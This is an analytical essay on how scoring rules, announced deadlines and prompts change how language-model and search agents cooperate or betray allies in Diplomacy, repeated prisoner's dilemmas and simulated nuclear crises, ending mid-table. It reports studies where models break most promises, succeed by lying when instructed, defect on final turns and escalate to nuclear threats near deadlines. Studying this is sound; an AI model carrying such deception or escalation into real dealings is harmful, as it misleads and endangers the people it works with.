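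| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

The calculation predicts Gemini's collapse when the game had a 75% chance of ending. GPT-4o mini cooperated more when the game was likely to be short, and the other players exploited it until it had no copies left. In one explanation, it wrote that the game had a 75% chance of ending, but that cooperation could build trust if play continued. Gemini's explanations also mentioned the likely length of the game more often.

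Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, and the mix of opponents changed as successful players multiplied. Gemini had 16 of the 24 places by the end of the 75% tournament, so it increasingly faced copies of itself that were also defecting. Both problems make the exact rates hard to interpret, but a fall from 77% to 2% is too large to dismiss.

Affonso tested 25 models in games with an announced length, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, more than 54% of the time in each round through the ninth, and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, while GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round. Gemini 3 Pro's pattern is the closest to a last-turn stab, since it stopped cooperating when its opponent could no longer respond. But it didn't follow backward induction fully,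 which would have meant defecting from the first round.

Affonso suggested that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but the experiment couldn't rule out that they didn't apply backward induction. In the game with the hidden 15-round ending from *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round. Comparing this with Gemini 3 Pro's final round suggests that announcing the end matters, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

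A model can also react to the type of ending without counting down to it. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the number of rounds was uncertain than when it was fixed, but showed no sign of reasoning backward from the last round. Smaller models behaved the same under both kinds of ending. If told that a Diplomacy game ends in 1907, a model like the larger one might play more aggressively throughout rather than waiting until fall 1907 to betray an ally.

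### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used a game that is closer to Diplomacy in some ways. Two models led rival nuclear powers. Each turn, they announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the side that acted more aggressively gained territory. A large enough lead ended the game at once. Otherwise, the side with more territory won when time ran out.

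Payne ran 21 games, including three in which a model played a copy of itself. Nine had no announced deadline and twelve had one after 12, 15 or 20 turns. In the 18 games between different models, the wins and losses were:

| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline, where it usually showed restraint and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games and became much more aggressive, sometimes at the very end. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11 and predicted nothing worse than a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Six of the twelve deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline.

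The deadline may not have caused the whole change, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the model's government faced destruction, and in another, it had to strike first or face annihilation. Payne acknowledged that he couldn't fully separate the two effects. In an explanation quoted in his summary *Shall we play a game?* (2026), GPT-5.2 called the risk "high but rational under existential stakes", which refers to the story as much as to the time limit.

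The games without a deadline also had a 40-turn limit, which the models were told about. In one such game, GPT-5.2 played itself for all 40 turns. One side slowly lost territory, yet neither went beyond nuclear signaling. The stated limit was evidently not enough to make GPT-5.2 attack. The deadline scenarios' urgent wording, or their explicit statement of what would happen when time ran out, may have mattered more.

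### From small games to Diplomacy

In these experiments, some models changed their behavior when the prompt described how the game would end, and the change differed greatly between models. The experiments didn't measure how often a model would stab an ally in the fall of 1907 in Diplomacy. The games had only two players, so nobody could form a new alliance against a traitor or give victory to a third player. The prisoner's dilemma prompt also included the exact payoff for defection, whereas Diplomacy players have to find an attack that works and estimate what they would lose by making it.

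The incentive to defect on the last turn may be stronger in Diplomacy than in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Prisoner's dilemma players earn points every round, so a player who defects in the tenth and last round, after nine rounds of mutual cooperation, raises their total from 30 to 32, or about 7%. Center-count scoring uses only the final board, so taking three centers on the last turn raises B's score by 30%.

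None of these experiments used Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which introduced software for language models to play full-press Diplomacy, mentions longer games as a possible extension. It also reports that models broke 60–78% of their promises to support one another or attack together. Because models break promises so often throughout the game, a researcher testing whether a known end year leads to more betrayal would need to compare the final fall turn with the same turn in games that continue.

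To test whether models respond to the end year, the scoring rule or both, a researcher could give the same models the same powers, tell half the groups that the game ends in 1907 and the other half that it ends in 1912, and compare their orders in fall 1907. The researcher could run the test under both center-count and draw-size scoring, explaining the rule to the players each time. If models respond to the score as well as the date, attacks on allies should rise most in the groups that expect to stop in 1907 and play under center-count scoring. If attacks rise just as much under draw-size scoring, the models are probably reacting to the deadline itself.

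## How a score reaches a language-model agent

A scoring rule that exists only in a researcher's evaluation software cannot affect a language model's orders, because the model has only what it learned in training and what its prompt contains. A human player, by contrast, can look up the rule before the first turn.

Suppose a researcher scores games by center count and stops them after the fall of 1907. That fall, a model playing B has to decide whether to take three centers from its ally C. The rule could affect this decision in three ways:

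- **Training:** If the researcher rewarded the model for captured centers in earlier games, it may now be more likely to attack, even if the prompt never mentions points.
- **Search:** If a program compares possible orders before each turn, it can choose the attack because it predicts a higher final score.
- **Prompt:** If the prompt explains the rule, the model can work out that three centers are worth 8.8 percentage points.

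The researcher might instead apply the rule only after the game. B would then have given the same orders under any other rule, and only its score would change. The rule can still affect later games if people use the scores to decide which models or prompts to keep, because those games will then feature players that suit the rule.

### Rewards in training

In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues introduced DipNet, a neural network that plays without messages. They first trained it to imitate people, using more than 150,000 games. Then they had copies of it play all seven powers and adjusted the network to earn more reward.

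The reward was the average of two parts. The first gave 1 point for each center gained and took away 1 for each center lost. The second, given at the end of the game, was 34 points for a solo winner, or 34 points divided among the survivors of a draw in proportion to their centers. Since there are 34 centers, a draw in the invented position would give A, B, C and D 14, 10, 7 and 3 points for this second part.

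Over a whole game, the gains and losses add up to a power's final center count minus its starting count. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, a power that starts with s centers and finishes a draw with n gets

(n − s)/2 + n/2 = n − s/2.

Each extra center is therefore worth one point, as in center-count scoring. A solo with 18 centers gives (18 − s)/2 + 17, which is nine points more than a draw with 17. A power that loses to a solo keeps only the first part of this score. If C started with three centers, it would get 5.5 points from the draw and 3 from accepting A's offer, so it should refuse.

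Paquette and colleagues evaluated DipNet by counting how often it won, finished with the most centers, survived or was defeated. They also calculated ratings with TrueSkill, a system for games with many players, from the order in which the powers finished. A solo and a narrow lead in a draw both count as first place in these ratings, although they earned very different rewards in training. Paquette and colleagues mention only equal shares and shares proportional to centers as the usual ways to score a draw. The sum-of-squares scores that later papers report for DipNet come from new games that other researchers ran.

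The reward-based training barely changed DipNet's rating, which went from 28.1 after imitation to 27.4, but it changed how DipNet cooperated. The share of its support orders that went to other powers' units rose from 7.4% to 9.1%, but the share of those orders that made the difference between success and failure fell from 10.2% to 5.3%. Paquette and colleagues compared this with earlier findings that similar training fails to produce cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They tested only one reward, so the cause could be the points for centers or the many games DipNet played against itself.

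Anthony and colleagues, at DeepMind, also started with a network that imitated people. They repeatedly had it play games, choosing the moves it predicted would lead to better results, then trained it on those moves and results. They split the score for a draw equally among the survivors and allowed about 80 game years, so few games would have ended just because time ran out. After training, the agents spent less time at peace with powers they could reach, and they supported other powers' attacks more often and their defenses less often. Training can therefore change how an agent treats its neighbors without a written goal.

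### Scores used in search

Later in 2020, *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* introduced Meta's SearchBot, which uses sum-of-squares scoring while it plays. Before each turn, it works roughly as follows:

1. A network trained on human games lists likely sets of orders for every power.
2. The program tries combinations of these orders and plays each one forward for two or three movement phases, assuming that everyone then plays as the network predicts.
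3. A second part of the network estimates each power's final sum-of-squares score from the resulting position.
4. Over hundreds or thousands of rounds, the program gives more weight to orders that would have scored better against the other powers' choices.

One copy of the imitation network scored 20.2% against six copies of DipNet, while one copy of SearchBot scored 51.1%. SearchBot uses the same network, so the improvement came from its search, which chooses orders by their estimated score.

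The estimate, however, comes from games that people played under various scoring rules, so it predicts what usually happens to a position rather than what would happen if everyone wanted a high sum-of-squares score. SearchBot also receives the season but not the year, so if a researcher stopped its games in 1907, it would treat that fall like any other and could not plan a last-turn stab. DipNet's input also leaves out the year.

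SearchBot played 116 games against people on webDiplomacy, most of them under draw-size scoring, so it was often trying to maximize a different score from the one that decided its result. In B's position, SearchBot would value taking three of C's centers at about 15 percentage points if nobody could respond, although they would add nothing to B's draw-size score.

Meta's researchers later limited how far the search could depart from human play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, gave each player the goal of maximizing

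u − λD.

Here u is the expected score, D measures how far the player's choice of orders is from that of a network trained on human games, and λ sets the penalty for that difference. If the other players' orders are fixed, the player gets the best policy by multiplying the network's probability for each option by e^(u/λ), where u is that option's expected score, and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

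An invented example shows how λ controls the influence of the score. Suppose people in B's position attack C 10% of the time. The search predicts a sum-of-squares score of 0.433 for attacking and 0.282 for staying loyal. With λ = 1, B attacks 11% of the time, close to the human rate. With λ = 0.1, it attacks 33% of the time, and with λ = 0.02, more than 99%. Under draw-size scoring, both choices are worth 0.25, and B attacks 10% of the time whatever λ is. Two agents with the same scoring rule can thus differ greatly in how often they betray allies.

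In 2022, Meta extended this line of work to full-press Diplomacy with Cicero, which combined a language model with planning. Cicero inferred other players' intentions from their messages, chose a plan, and wrote messages to help carry it out. Over 40 games in an online league, its average score was more than twice that of its human opponents. *DipLLM* cites Meta's 2022 work as using sum-of-squares scoring. Because Cicero's messages supported its plan, the score could affect what it wrote even if its language model never saw a scoring rule.

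### Recent language-model agents

Later developers built agents around language models and scored them in different ways. The paper on Richelieu, a 2024 agent that learns by playing against itself, uses C-Diplo Argir, a version of the French rank-based system. The DipLLM paper reports the same four outcomes as DipNet alongside sum-of-squares scores.

Those four outcomes leave out much of what happens in a draw. In the invented position, B, C and D all count as survivors. B would still be only a survivor if it took three centers from C, but it would have the most centers if it took them from A. B's sum-of-squares score would rise after either attack.

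The table compares how these systems learned or received their goals with how researchers judged them.

| System | Trained on or told | Scored by | End of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet (2019) | Human games, then rewards for centers and solos | Four outcomes, and ratings based on finishing order | Solo or draw |
| DeepMind's agents (2020) | Human games, then results of their own games | Draw-size | Solo or about 80 game years |
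| SearchBot (2020) | Human games, with search for a high sum-of-squares score | Sum of squares, or the website's rule | Solo or draw |
| Diplodocus (2022) | Training and search that stay close to human play | Average score and Elo rating | Solo, draw or turn limit |
| Cicero (2022) | Language model combined with planning | Sum of squares | Solo or draw |
| Richelieu (2024) | Experience from its own games | C-Diplo Argir | Solo or draw |
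| DipLLM (2025) | Fine-tuning for Diplomacy | Sum of squares and four outcomes | Solo or draw |
| Off-the-shelf models (2025) | Prompt asking for 18 centers and giving the end year | Game Score | Solo or end of 1925 |

The off-the-shelf models in the last row come from *Democratizing Diplomacy*. They had no special training for the game and no program to calculate the value of their moves. Their goals could come only from the prompt and from whatever they had learned about Diplomacy in general training.

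### What the prompt asks for

*Democratizing Diplomacy* tested each model in 20 full-press games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Using the same power and opponents made the models easier to compare, but did not show how they would do as Turkey or against stronger players. Each movement phase began with three rounds of negotiation. The software described the board in words, listed the legal moves for each unit, and gave the model a private diary and a record of its relationships with the other powers.

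The standard prompt tells each power to achieve world domination by controlling 18 centers. The instructions for writing orders include the lines "Control 18 supply centers. Nothing else will do." They give no value to a draw, second place or survival, so the stated goal matches solo-only scoring. The prompt also gives the year the game ends, but doesn't explain what a power with 12 centers gets if nobody has won by then.

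These prompts advise models to expand aggressively and describe holding a unit in place as a wasted order in most cases, although they were meant to be simple baselines that would not bias the models' behavior. After each negotiation, the software prompts the model to summarize the moves it has agreed to and say whether it intends to carry them out, which at least reminds the model that it could break the agreement. The model also updates a list of its own goals, which the software includes in later prompts, so a goal it writes in 1903 can still influence its orders in 1904.

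### What the Game Score rewards

None of the published prompts mentions the Game Score that the researchers used to compare models. It is the sum of three numbers:

- the year in which France is eliminated, or 1925 if it survives
- France's center count in that year
- if France wins, the number of years left until 1925

Read literally, the formula gives these scores:

| France's result | Game Score |
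|---|---|
| Solo in 1915 with 18 centers | 1953 |
| Solo in 1925 with 18 centers | 1943 |
| Survives to 1925 with 17 centers | 1942 |
| Survives to 1925 with 10 centers | 1935 |
| Eliminated in 1915 | 1915 |

The reported averages range from 29.4 for Gemma-3-12B to 41.2 for OpenAI's o3, so the researchers apparently counted years from about 1900. This lowers every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking. An average of 41 could come from surviving with 16 centers in every game, or from winning in 1915 half the time and finishing with four centers in the rest.

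A solo in the final year scores just one point more than surviving with 17 centers, the same gain as from capturing any other center. The bonus for winning early is much larger. Suppose France would finish 1925 with 14 centers if it played safe, but with 10 if it tried to win and failed. An attempt in 1925 is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 50%. In 1915 the threshold is about 22%, because a solo that year earns ten extra points.

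Under the prompt, France should attempt the solo in either case, because only reaching 18 centers counts. If the attempt in 1925 has a 20% chance of success, making it lowers France's expected score from 1939 to 1936.6. A model that follows its instructions would then rank lower, on average, than one that ignores them and plays safe.

The formula also has no term for losing to another power's solo. Under a literal reading, France counts as alive until 1925 and keeps its centers, so it gets the same score as in a draw. If the software instead stopped counting years when a rival won, which the published formula doesn't include, France would lose ten points for a defeat in 1915 and have a strong reason to resist.

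The missing penalty would matter even more to a weak power such as D. If D expected to be eliminated in 1915, it would score 1915, but if it could survive with one center by helping A win, it would score 1926. Helping A would therefore gain D eleven points, whereas under draw-size scoring it would get zero either way. The benchmark did not create this incentive, because it scored only France and its prompts didn't explain the rule to any player, but a researcher would create it by adding the formula to every player's prompt.

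### When keeping friends costs points

o3 and Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the two highest average scores. The other powers rated their relationships with o3 much more favorably, even when it had grown large. *Democratizing Diplomacy* suggests that these good relationships may have held o3 back by making it reluctant to take centers from allies. To test this, the researchers ran the same benchmark without negotiation.

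With negotiation, o3 scored 0.65 points more than Kimi-K2, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.79). Without negotiation, it scored 3.1 points more (p = 0.021), equivalent to about three more centers per game or a win three years earlier. This fits the idea that o3's agreements restrained it, although neither prompt offered points for keeping them.

The evidence is weaker than the two p-values suggest, because neither tests whether negotiation changed o3's advantage. The published figures imply standard errors of about 2.4 points with negotiation and 1.3 without. The advantage grew by 2.45 points, with a standard error of about 2.8, so this change could also be due to chance. Negotiation may have helped Kimi-K2 rather than held o3 back.

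A game between Kimi-K2 and o3 raises another question about the stated goal. Kimi-K2, playing Turkey, gave Constantinople to o3's Russia in exchange for a ceasefire, although its position was still defensible. Russia then moved to take more Turkish territory. In 1905, o3 offered Turkey an "honourable exit" in return for disbanding its fleet in Syria. Kimi-K2 agreed and passed on information about Italy's plans.

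*Democratizing Diplomacy* interprets this as submission to a stronger opponent. The final surrender also fits the goal in the prompt, since a player that can no longer reach 18 centers loses nothing by giving up. The Game Score would have given Turkey a point for each further year it survived. But that goal doesn't explain why Kimi-K2 gave up Constantinople, since losing it made a solo win much less likely.

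### Do instructions act as goals?

The clearest evidence that prompting can change results comes from three increasingly aggressive versions of a prompt. The first told models to support their own attacks before their allies' moves. The second said that nearly every hold was wasted and that even a failed attack forces an enemy to defend. The third said that holding never wins, required models to name at least one center they would capture, and described their units as "conquistadors, not castle guards".

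Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, held its units in place in 58.9% of orders with the original prompt, and in 45.8%, 40.8% and 24.1% with the three new versions. Devstral-Small, playing France, won three of ten games with the original prompt and nine of ten with the most aggressive one, while capturing nearly twice as many centers. If the two prompts were equally good, a difference in wins this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

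Both prompts set a final goal of 18 centers, but the new one added a smaller goal for every turn, much as DipNet's reward gave points for each capture without waiting for the end of the game. Devstral-Small did far better with this immediate target than with the distant one alone. A prompt to protect a draw might change its play just as much, but the experiment didn't test one.

The new prompts also taught the models how to play. The third version included more examples of support orders, and Mistral-Small's success rate for these orders rose by 18%. Models often settled on a move but wrote an order for it that the game rejected, which happened with 6–14% of orders in the main benchmark. In separate tests, Devstral-Small wrote more successful orders when the prompt repeated the list of possible moves, explained support with twelve examples, or left out past orders. Some of the extra wins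 may therefore reflect better orders rather than more aggressive play. A researcher could separate these effects by keeping the examples and replacing the aggressive language with neutral wording.

Poor execution can also look like betrayal. The models that judged whether France had kept its promises counted a failure to provide promised support as a broken promise, so France might appear disloyal if it tried to give Italy the support it had promised but wrote the order incorrectly.

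In another experiment, researchers gave a model a goal unrelated to capturing centers. All six other powers considered Turkey an enemy, and the researchers told the model playing Turkey to improve these relationships in one negotiation phase. They also told it which method to use, such as reason, a sincere apology or a lie, and ran 20 trials for each method. *Democratizing Diplomacy* found that lying and apologizing worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, which had little effect. The instructions therefore changed Turkey's negotiating enough to affect how the other powers responded, at least when Mistral-Small controlled all of them.

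These experiments support treating a model's instructions as its goals, but they don't justify assuming that it follows them perfectly. A model can misunderstand the goal, fail to write a legal order, or keep a promise that the goal gives it no reason to keep. A researcher who wants to know how models respond to draw-size scoring needs to add the rule to the prompt, but that may not be enough.

### When scores select the players

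A score applied after the game usually affects only the ranking. In Bakhtin and colleagues' tournament with human players, the agent Diplodocus-Low ranked second by average score but third, for the same moves, by Elo rating, which adjusts for the strength of its opponents and the power it played. The researchers also asked human experts to judge the agents from anonymized games. All chose one of the two Diplodocus agents as the strongest, though they disagreed about which.

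A score can affect play when people use it to choose what competes next. In Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, an online Diplomacy league, people enter prompts rather than their own models. The language model Claude plays all seven powers, each with a different entrant's prompt. If nobody has won by the turn limit, each player scores their share of the centers. The results determine the prompts' ratings on a public ladder.

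Suppose two prompts for B differ only in their last-turn instruction. The first is to respect B's alliance with C, and the second is to take any undefended center. If the attack gains three centers, B scores 38.2% instead of 29.4%. Over many games, the second prompt should rise on the ladder, and other entrants may copy it. Claude could then betray allies more often throughout the league, even though nobody retrained it and neither prompt mentions points. Under draw-size scoring, both prompts would get the same result from this position, so the attack would not improve the second prompt's place on the ladder.

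Softmax tells entrants that giving centers to an ally at the end lowers their own score, so they don't have to discover this by trial and error. Players can attach formal promises to their messages, and the software marks each broken promise on the map. But the league hides which prompt controls which power, so other players cannot recognize a traitor in the next game. A prompt that recommends betrayal on the last turn therefore gains centers without damaging its reputation.

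Researchers can create the same pressure when they revise prompts between experiments. The aggressive prompts in *Democratizing Diplomacy* came from efforts to reduce holds and make orders more successful, while the benchmark kept the simpler baseline prompts. Choosing prompts by Game Score instead would probably have favored early wins and safe survival over risky attempts to win in 1925. The models could have learned to play that way from the revised instructions without seeing the formula.

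## Why rankings of models can reverse

Two models can swap places in a ranking for two reasons. A researcher can rescore finished games under another rule, which changes the scores but not the play. A researcher can also tell the players before a game starts that it has a different scoring rule or end year, which may change how they play. Both effects are easy to confuse with luck because many studies include few games.

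### One set of games, several rankings

Suppose agent X wins 27% of its games outright and loses all its centers in the rest. Agent Y never wins, and all its games end in the invented position, where Y takes B's place with ten centers and the other survivors hold 14, 7 and 3.

The comparison below includes C-Diplo Argir, a rank-based scoring system. According to *Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024), a solo winner earns 93 points and each of the six losers gets 1. In a draw, the top three places earn 37, 14 and 7 points, and every player also gets one point for taking part and one for each center.

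| Scoring rule | X | Y | Leader | Solo rate at which X draws level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo-only (%) | 27 | 0 | X | 0% |
| Draw-size (%) | 27 | 25 | X | 25% |
| C-Diplo Argir (points) | 25.8 | 25 | X | 26.1% |
| Sum of squares (%) | 27 | 28.2 | Y | 28.2% |
| Center count, solo worth 100% | 27 | 29.4 | Y | 29.4% |
| Center count, no solo bonus (centers) | 4.9 | 10 | Y | 55.6% |

The order depends on how much Y's second place is worth relative to a solo. Under solo-only scoring, second place is worth nothing, so a single win would put X ahead. With plain center counts, ten centers are worth more than half as much as a win with 18, so X would have to win most of its games to catch up. The Game Score from *Democratizing Diplomacy* would also put Y ahead. If X's wins came in 1915 and its eliminations in 1910, it would average 21.6 points, counting years from 1900, while Y would get 35 for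 surviving to 1925 with ten centers.

The end year can also reverse a ranking. If one model usually falls from 12 centers in 1907 to six in 1912, while another grows from seven to 11, a researcher who counts centers in 1907 will rank the first model higher, and one who counts them in 1912 will rank the second higher.

Two measures of success can also agree. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) studied human games from webDiplomacy and measured success by the centers a player gained each year and by who eventually won. All eight tactics they tracked, including apologies, compliments and discussion of moves, were more common among players who gained centers, and eventual winners used such tactics more than losers did. Active negotiation was therefore associated with success on both measures, though this may partly reflect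 how much people wrote, since longer messages contained more of every tactic.

### Re-scoring DipLLM's results

In *DipLLM*'s main experiment, one copy of an agent played against six copies of another, with no messages. Two of the five agents, DORA and DNVI, came from earlier work by Meta's researchers. DORA learned from scratch by reinforcement learning, while DNVI started from networks that imitated people. The published results, in percent, were:

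| Agent | Won | Survived | Lost all centers | Sum-of-squares score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipLLM | 22.3 | 50.3 | 27.4 | 23.0 |
| Cicero | 20.5 | 50.1 | 29.4 | 20.8 |
| DNVI | 4.3 | 35.8 | 59.9 | 6.6 |
| DORA | 4.7 | 33.0 | 62.3 | 5.7 |
| DipNet | 1.1 | 30.1 | 68.8 | 1.8 |

DORA ranks third by solos and DNVI ranks third by sum of squares. The other three keep their places.

To re-score the games under another rule, a researcher has to put a value on survival. If surviving is worth v on average, DORA scores 4.7 + 33.0v and DNVI scores 4.3 + 35.8v. DNVI leads if v is greater than 0.4/2.8, or 14.3%.

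Draw-size scoring gives each survivor of a draw at least 14.3%, because at most seven powers can share it. But *DipLLM* also counts a power as having survived if it still had a center when another power won, and draw-size scoring gives that power zero. If every draw had four survivors, DNVI would lead only if fewer than 43% of the recorded survivals came in games that another power won. *DipLLM* reports neither that percentage nor the number of survivors per draw, so either agent could be ahead under draw-size scoring.

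DipLLM's first place is more secure because it won more often than Cicero and survived about as often. Cicero could overtake it only if Cicero's survivals scored, on average, nearly four percentage points more than DipLLM's.

A separate column for finishing with the most centers might have helped with rank-based scoring, but its figures are inconsistent. A winner always has the most centers, yet DORA won 4.7% of its games and had the most centers in only 3.9%. The column can't refer only to draws either, because in a second experiment, against OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, DipLLM won 69.7% of games and had the most centers in 68.2%, and these add up to more than 100%.

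The second experiment also shows that *DipLLM* used an unusual version of sum-of-squares scoring. DipLLM had a 69.7% win rate but scored 60.7%, which would be impossible if each solo counted as 100%. The published formula has no exception for solos, so a winner with 18 centers gets between 56% and 88%, depending on how the others divide the remaining 16, and the losers keep a share. Full credit for solos would reduce DNVI's 0.9-point lead over DORA by less than 0.2 points if their wins were similar. Removing the losers' shares could change the lead by more, in either direction.

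The survival rates are misleading by themselves because they don't count winners as survivors. *DipLLM* marks a higher rate as better, but in the second experiment o3-mini had the highest rate, at 51.9%, and the DipLLM agent had the lowest, at 27.1%, because it usually won.

Researchers often compare results with 14.3%, the average score for seven equal players. This works for any score that adds up to 100% in every game, but solo win rates add up to 100% only if no games are drawn. If a third of games are draws, seven equal players each win 9.5% of games on average. In one test, DipLLM won 13.1% of games but had a sum-of-squares score of 16.7%, so it could look worse than average by win rate and better than average by sum-of-squares.

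### Re-scoring Richelieu's results

Guan and colleagues tested Richelieu against Cicero in full-press games. They count every power that loses to a solo as defeated, so each power has exactly one of four outcomes. In one set of games, Richelieu played four powers and Cicero played three. In another, they swapped these numbers. The average results per power, in percent, were:

| Agent | Won | Led a draw | Survived a draw without leading | Defeated | Draw-size score |
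|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richelieu, four powers | 6.8 | 8.6 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 14.6 |
| Cicero, three powers | 6.0 | 6.9 | 41.9 | 45.2 | 13.8 |
| Richelieu, three powers | 6.7 | 8.3 | 40.8 | 44.2 | 14.6 |
| Cicero, four powers | 6.1 | 7.0 | 41.9 | 45.0 | 14.0 |

Guan and colleagues didn't publish the last column or the number of survivors, but both can be calculated from their other figures. In the first set, the four Richelieu powers and three Cicero powers together won 45.4% of games, so 54.6% were draws. Adding the survival rates of all seven powers gives 3.41 draw survivors per game, counting games without a draw as zero. Draws therefore averaged 3.41/0.546, or about 6.2, survivors, so each survivor gets about 16% of the points under draw-size scoring.

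This assumes that Richelieu's draws were as large as Cicero's. Cicero would take the lead only if its draws were worth about 1.6 percentage points more on average, which is unlikely because both agents played in the same games.

Richelieu therefore leads under solo-only and draw-size scoring. Guan and colleagues report that it also scored about 10% more than Cicero under C-Diplo Argir. Cicero leads only in the survival column, because Richelieu more often won or led the draw. Nobody can calculate the sum-of-squares scores without center counts.

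A draw with 6.2 survivors is unusually large compared with the high-stakes human games discussed earlier, which averaged between three and four. Richelieu and Cicero may have stopped playing before anyone could eliminate weak powers, or they may have been poor at eliminating them. Either way, draw-size scoring gives nearly the same result to everyone who reaches a draw, so most of Richelieu's advantage comes from its additional solos.

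### What a study needs to publish

For other people to re-score its games, a study needs to publish the following for each one:

- the final center count of all seven powers
- how the game ended, whether by a solo, an agreed draw, a time limit or a technical failure
- every power's center count at the end of each year
- the model and prompt that played each power
- the goal, scoring rule and end year that the players knew about

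Final center counts are enough to calculate scores under every rule in the X and Y comparison except the Game Score, which also requires the year of a win or elimination. Average center counts are much less useful because a power's score can depend on how the other centers are divided. Under sum-of-squares scoring, a power with ten centers scores 28.2% in the invented position, but 51% if the other six powers have four each.

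Technical failures need a separate label because they can look like strategic defeats. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a test of planning and negotiation that includes Diplomacy, allowed a model to retry an illegal move up to ten times before it automatically lost. A researcher studying alliances might want to exclude those losses, while one choosing a model to deploy might want to keep them.

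Yearly counts show who would have led if the game had stopped earlier, but not how the models would have played if they had been told about the earlier ending. The last item on the list shows what the models were told about the game they were playing.

### Rankings that reverse by chance

Suppose one model wins 25% of its games and another wins 14.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

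n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

games per model. With p₁ = 0.25 and p₂ = 0.143, this comes to about 210.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* played 20 games per model in its main benchmark. Over 20 games, the weaker of these two models would win more games than the stronger one 14% of the time and tie it 11% of the time. If a researcher ranked ten equally good models, each with a long-run win rate of 14.3%, the top-ranked model would win at least five of its 20 games (25%) about 80% of the time. Its win rate would probably fall if the researcher repeated the test.

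The number of games needed to show which model leads also depends on the scoring rule. X either wins or loses everything, while Y gets the same score every time. About 20 games are enough to show that Y leads by plain center counts. Showing that X leads under draw-size scoring takes about 3,900 of X's games, and showing that Y leads under sum-of-squares scoring takes about 9,900. In a 20-game test, X would win at least six games 46% of the time, which would put it ahead of Y under both draw-size and sum-of-squares scoring.

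Richelieu's lead over Cicero is also hard to distinguish from luck. Guan and colleagues say they typically played 1,000 games. In the first set of results, the four copies of Richelieu each won between 6.2% and 7.4% of games, a wider spread than the 0.8-point gap between the two agents' averages. Over 1,000 games, two equal agents would differ by at least 0.8 points about 19% of the time. Combining both sets of results lowers this to about 10%, which is still weak evidence. The researchers would need about 4,500 games for an 80% chance of confirming a 0.8-point difference.

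DORA's win rate is only 0.4 percentage points higher than DNVI's. The small standard errors in *DipLLM*, which make this lead look reliable, are inconsistent with one another. If the games were independent, the error for DipLLM's survival rate would imply about 5,000 games, while the error for its defeat rate would imply more than 80,000. With 5,000 games per agent, a lead this small could easily be due to chance.

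Researchers can make comparisons fairer by having every model play each of the seven powers equally often against the same opponents. They can also report the uncertainty in each score and avoid ranking models whose results are too close to tell apart.

### When players know the rule

Re-scoring keeps the orders fixed, so it can miss a reversal that would appear if the players knew about the new rule. Suppose models M and N each play B on the last turn, and an attack on C has a 10% chance of letting A win. M attacks only if the rule it knows makes this worthwhile. N always attacks and is better at it, taking four centers to M's three. If a solo cancels the losers' scores, their expected results, in percent, are:

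| Rule the players know | Rule used for the score | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center count | Center count | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Center count | Draw-size | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Draw-size | Draw-size | 25 | 22.5 |

N leads when the players know that their games are scored by center count. Re-scoring the same games by draw size gives a tie, because both models attacked and took the same risk. If the researcher instead explains draw-size scoring before the game, M stays loyal and takes the lead.

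Known deadlines may have reversed the ranking of models in Payne's nuclear-crisis games. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best record in games without a deadline, and GPT-5.2 had the best record in games with one. The stories also differed, which could explain the change.

*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), by Mukobi and colleagues, changed the players' goal to collecting as many welfare points as they can before the game ends. A power can keep fewer units than it has centers, and each year it earns one welfare point for every center that isn't supporting a unit.

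This makes peace valuable in itself. If B has ten centers and ten units, it earns nothing. If it trusts its neighbors enough to keep only four units, it earns six points a year, twice what it could earn from three of C's centers. However, a power with few units is easier to attack. Mukobi and colleagues found that the best language models of the time achieved high combined welfare but that other players could exploit them.

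A model that keeps the peace in Welfare Diplomacy might still betray its allies in the ordinary game. Welfare Diplomacy changed the available moves as well as the scoring, because disarming became a useful choice, so comparing the two games can't isolate the effect of the scoring.

A more recent experiment changed the players' instructions but kept the rule for winning. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a four-player game based on Risk, a board game of conquest. Each player has a secret objective of controlling two of the map's four regions, and the first to do so wins. Players can negotiate privately, but nothing forces them to keep their agreements.

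The secret objectives give some players more reason to cooperate than others, but they don't change the reward for winning, and there is no prize for second place. The experiment therefore resembles solo-only scoring throughout and can't show how models would respond if a draw or a large territory became valuable.

O'Neill and colleagues used a mixed group of six models and tested changes to their prompts from 162 starting positions. The agents had these results:

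| Prompt or restriction | Win rate | p-value for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 22.2% | – |
| No negotiation | 12.3% | 0.013 |
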